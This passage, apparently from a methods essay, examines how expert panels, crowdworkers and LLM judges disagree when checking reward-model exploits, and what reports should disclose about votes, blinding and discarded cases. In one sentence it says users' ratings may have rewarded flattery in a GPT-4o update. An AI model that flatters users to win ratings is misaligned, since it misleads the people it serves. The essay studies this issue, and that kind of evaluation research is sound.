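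However, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be plain inconsistency, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with borderline cell changes repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

### Does discussion find the better answer?

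DeepResearch RewardBench tests whether reward models can pick the best of two to four AI-written research reports. Three annotators, each with a doctorate or studying for one, independently ranked the reports for each task. They agreed 63 percent of the time at first and about 85 percent after discussing their disagreements. Liu and colleagues discarded the cases on which the annotators still couldn't agree, because each report might have its own advantages and there might be no clear winner.

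The rise to 85 percent could mean that the verdicts improved. One annotator might point out that a report cites a paper that doesn't exist, and the other two might check and change their minds. But agreement would rise just as much if a student gave way to a more senior colleague, or if the person in the minority got tired of arguing.

One way to find out is to give the disputed cases to a second panel that has no contact with the first. The two panels should usually reach the same verdict if discussion brings out facts, but should agree little more often than individual experts do if each panel follows its most confident member. Two panels with the same training could still make the same mistake, so the test should include some answers with known errors.

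An easier check is to keep each expert's first verdict. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses a dataset that keeps two experts' independent labels alongside their later consensus, including 336 passages of speech on which they first disagreed. With records like these, anyone can see whether the consensus usually matched the same expert's first label.

When two experts disagree, having a third cast the deciding vote avoids the pressure of a meeting. But the first two votes cancel out, so the two-to-one result provides only about as much evidence as the third expert's opinion alone.

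### What happens to the cases nobody can settle

Suppose an LLM judge flags 100 answers as overrated, and three physicians review them. The physicians all reject 62 answers, all accept 12, and split on 26. After discussion, they reject another 14 and accept another 4, which leaves 8 unresolved.

The researchers could report 62 confirmed exploits, based on the unanimous first votes, or 76, based on the verdicts after discussion. If they discard the unresolved cases, they can also report that the panel confirmed 76 of 92 answers, or 83 percent, instead of 76 percent of all the answers it reviewed. Each number is accurate, but a reader who sees only the 83 percent figure can't tell that the physicians initially disagreed on a quarter of the answers.

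Discarding unresolved cases makes sense for a benchmark, where a question without a clear answer only adds noise to the scores. It is harder to defend in a study of how often a reward model fails, since those cases, in which the model may not have made an error, are part of the result.

Liu and colleagues also removed cases in which people completely disagreed with the AI scores behind the original rankings. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, used a similar filter for 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. Automatic scoring selected the better answer in each pair, one of five master's students in law checked the choice against a rubric, and the team kept the pair only if the student agreed. This kind of filter lets people reject an automatic verdict but not replace it with their own. If researchers confirmed exploits the same way, every remaining exploit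 would have human support, but the record would omit the false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also ran a double-blind check on 5 percent of the pairs. The annotators agreed with each other 79.2 percent of the time, or 83.9 percent excluding ties. Agreement was lowest on legal analysis, at 64.7 percent, and highest on drafting legal documents, at 96.2 percent, although both figures are based on few pairs.

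The result for drafting is surprising because drafting seems to leave more room for taste than the other tasks. The students could read the automatic scorer's reasoning for these long documents when they verified the pairs. If they could also read it during the double-blind check, they may have agreed because they followed the same advice.

High agreement is not a sign of expertise. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, describe a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, whose labels come only from language models. When they rebuilt its pairs using other models' labels, 91.7 percent kept the same winner. That is higher than the law students' rate, but models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

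### Experts and ordinary annotators on the same answers

In MultiPref, the dataset of open-ended requests discussed earlier, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of pairs. To compare the groups, Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

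Expertise may not be the reason the two groups choose opposite winners. Suppose all four annotators come from one group, there are no ties, and each matches the majority view 76 percent of the time, as in the earlier illustration. When the first two agree with each other and so do the last two, the two sides will still choose opposite winners about 16 percent of the time. MultiPref has only two annotators from each group for each pair of responses, so it can't show how much of the 9.2 percent is ordinary noise.

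Two experts can both confirm an exploit that two other careful people would both reject. Averages can hide this disagreement. In MultiPref, both groups ranked the six language models in the same order because reversals in one direction largely cancelled out those in the other. Reversals can't cancel out when an exploit claim rests on a single pair.

Jha also tested three LLM judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Researchers who test a judge only against crowdworkers may therefore overestimate how well it can stand in for experts.

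MultiPref's overall verdicts mix facts with style, and the advantage of expertise should be clearest on facts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists tested a system that answers questions about research papers. One checked the paper to see whether the system had used the right sections and whether its information came from the text or the figures. Another noticed that an answer made no sense because two of the states it described can't occur together, an error that even a careful reader could miss without that knowledge.

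Experts and ordinary annotators can also differ over tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups judged replies to people in distress. In 48 percent of the conversations in which experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. In another dataset, crowdworkers saw a strong expression of understanding in 50 percent of conversations, compared with 20 percent for experts.

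The experts may have noticed empty phrases that the crowdworkers took for sympathy. But the experts were applying definitions from research on empathy, while the crowdworkers may have understood the same terms in their everyday sense. The comparison also doesn't show which replies would have comforted the people who needed support.

In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), ordinary readers consistently preferred fact-checks written by AI. Those texts scored lower than human ones on experts' standards for health communication, such as the use of persuasive strategies and appeals to moral and social values. Readers seem to have liked their clear structure and neutral tone. Disliking persuasion seems a weak reason to call the readers mistaken. The experts would have a much stronger case for overruling them if the AI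 texts had left them believing more false things about the virus.

### Who is an expert on length or poetry?

In medicine, researchers can check an expert's claim against independent evidence, such as a dosing table or patient outcomes. They can also test some claims about style. An editor who says that a long answer buries its main point is predicting that readers will miss it, and researchers can ask readers what they remember. Similarly, a counsellor who calls a reply dismissive is predicting how it will make someone feel.

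Other claims about style predict nothing. An experienced poet can show that a line breaks the metre or repeats a cliché, and readers may come to agree once they see it. But if the poet prefers the darker of two poems and most readers prefer the cheerful one, the poet has no further fact to point to. A panel of poets would then only measure what poets prefer, which is useful to a developer who wants to please poets but can't show that other readers are wrong.

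The same applies to length. An expert on exercise can confirm that both answers about its health benefits are accurate and omit nothing a reader needs for safety, but how much detail the reader wants is outside that expertise. Professional judgements often include such preferences. In GDPval, graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and work by GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

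### Experts, users or both

Experts have a strong claim to overrule users who can't see a fault, such as a wrong dose, or when the fault would harm someone else. An answer that recommends storing together two chemicals that could catch fire endangers the neighbours as well as the reader, even if the reader liked it.

Users have a strong claim to judge answers because the answers are for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose which answer to their own query they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't suggest that a more personal answer was better. Experts could not have chosen for them, because experts don't know whether a particular person wants a chatbot to bring up details of their life. But the study's repeat test showed that users can be unsure of this themselves.

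Experts also bring professional values that users may not share. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree. A cautious doctor might reject an accurate answer because it doesn't urge the reader to make an appointment. That judgment depends partly on how much risk the doctor thinks other people should take, which medical training doesn't settle.

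Researchers can reduce the conflict between experts and users by asking each group different questions. Experts can identify errors and estimate the harm they could do, and users can say which answer they prefer after reading the experts' findings. Researchers can then report both results.

A report that gives only an expert panel's verdict can make a difference in taste look as serious as a dangerous error. Suppose all five pharmacists on a panel find a dangerous dose in answer A, but 70 of 100 users prefer A before they hear about it. The developer learns that users don't notice this fault, so training on their ratings would reward it, much as users' ratings may have rewarded flattery in the GPT-4o update. Now suppose all five editors on a panel prefer answer B because it is more elegant, and 70 of 100 users still prefer A after hearing why. In this case, the developer has found a difference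 in taste.

Reporting both verdicts requires two groups of people, and it doesn't tell the developer which label to use for retraining. But it does stop the developer from treating the editors' taste as a safety finding.

### What readers need to check a panel's verdict

Readers need to know who was on an expert panel and how the researchers checked the members' expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5 percent of the time and other crowdworkers 69.0 percent, while local students with expertise in English reached 80.8 percent. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's description of expertise didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. A report that called both the students and the self-described experts "English-language experts"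 would have hidden the difference between them. A report should also mention any panel members who helped design the search, because they may be inclined to confirm what it found.

A panel's report should describe what each expert could see. Members shouldn't know which answer the reward model preferred, which answer came from the search, or how their colleagues voted. Hiding model names may not be enough. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them from the files their graders compared, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with a low opinion of AI could have acted on those clues. If members saw an automatic scorer's reasoning, the report should say so, because their votes were then not fully independent.

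Readers also need every vote cast before the discussion, along with the final verdicts. In the example with three physicians, readers could then see that 14 of the 76 confirmed exploits depended on someone changing their mind, and examine those 14 more closely.

Finally, the report should list the discarded cases and the reason for each. If the experts couldn't agree on a winner, the case is weak evidence against the reward model. If they sided with the reward model against the LLM judge that flagged the answer, the case is evidence in its favour.
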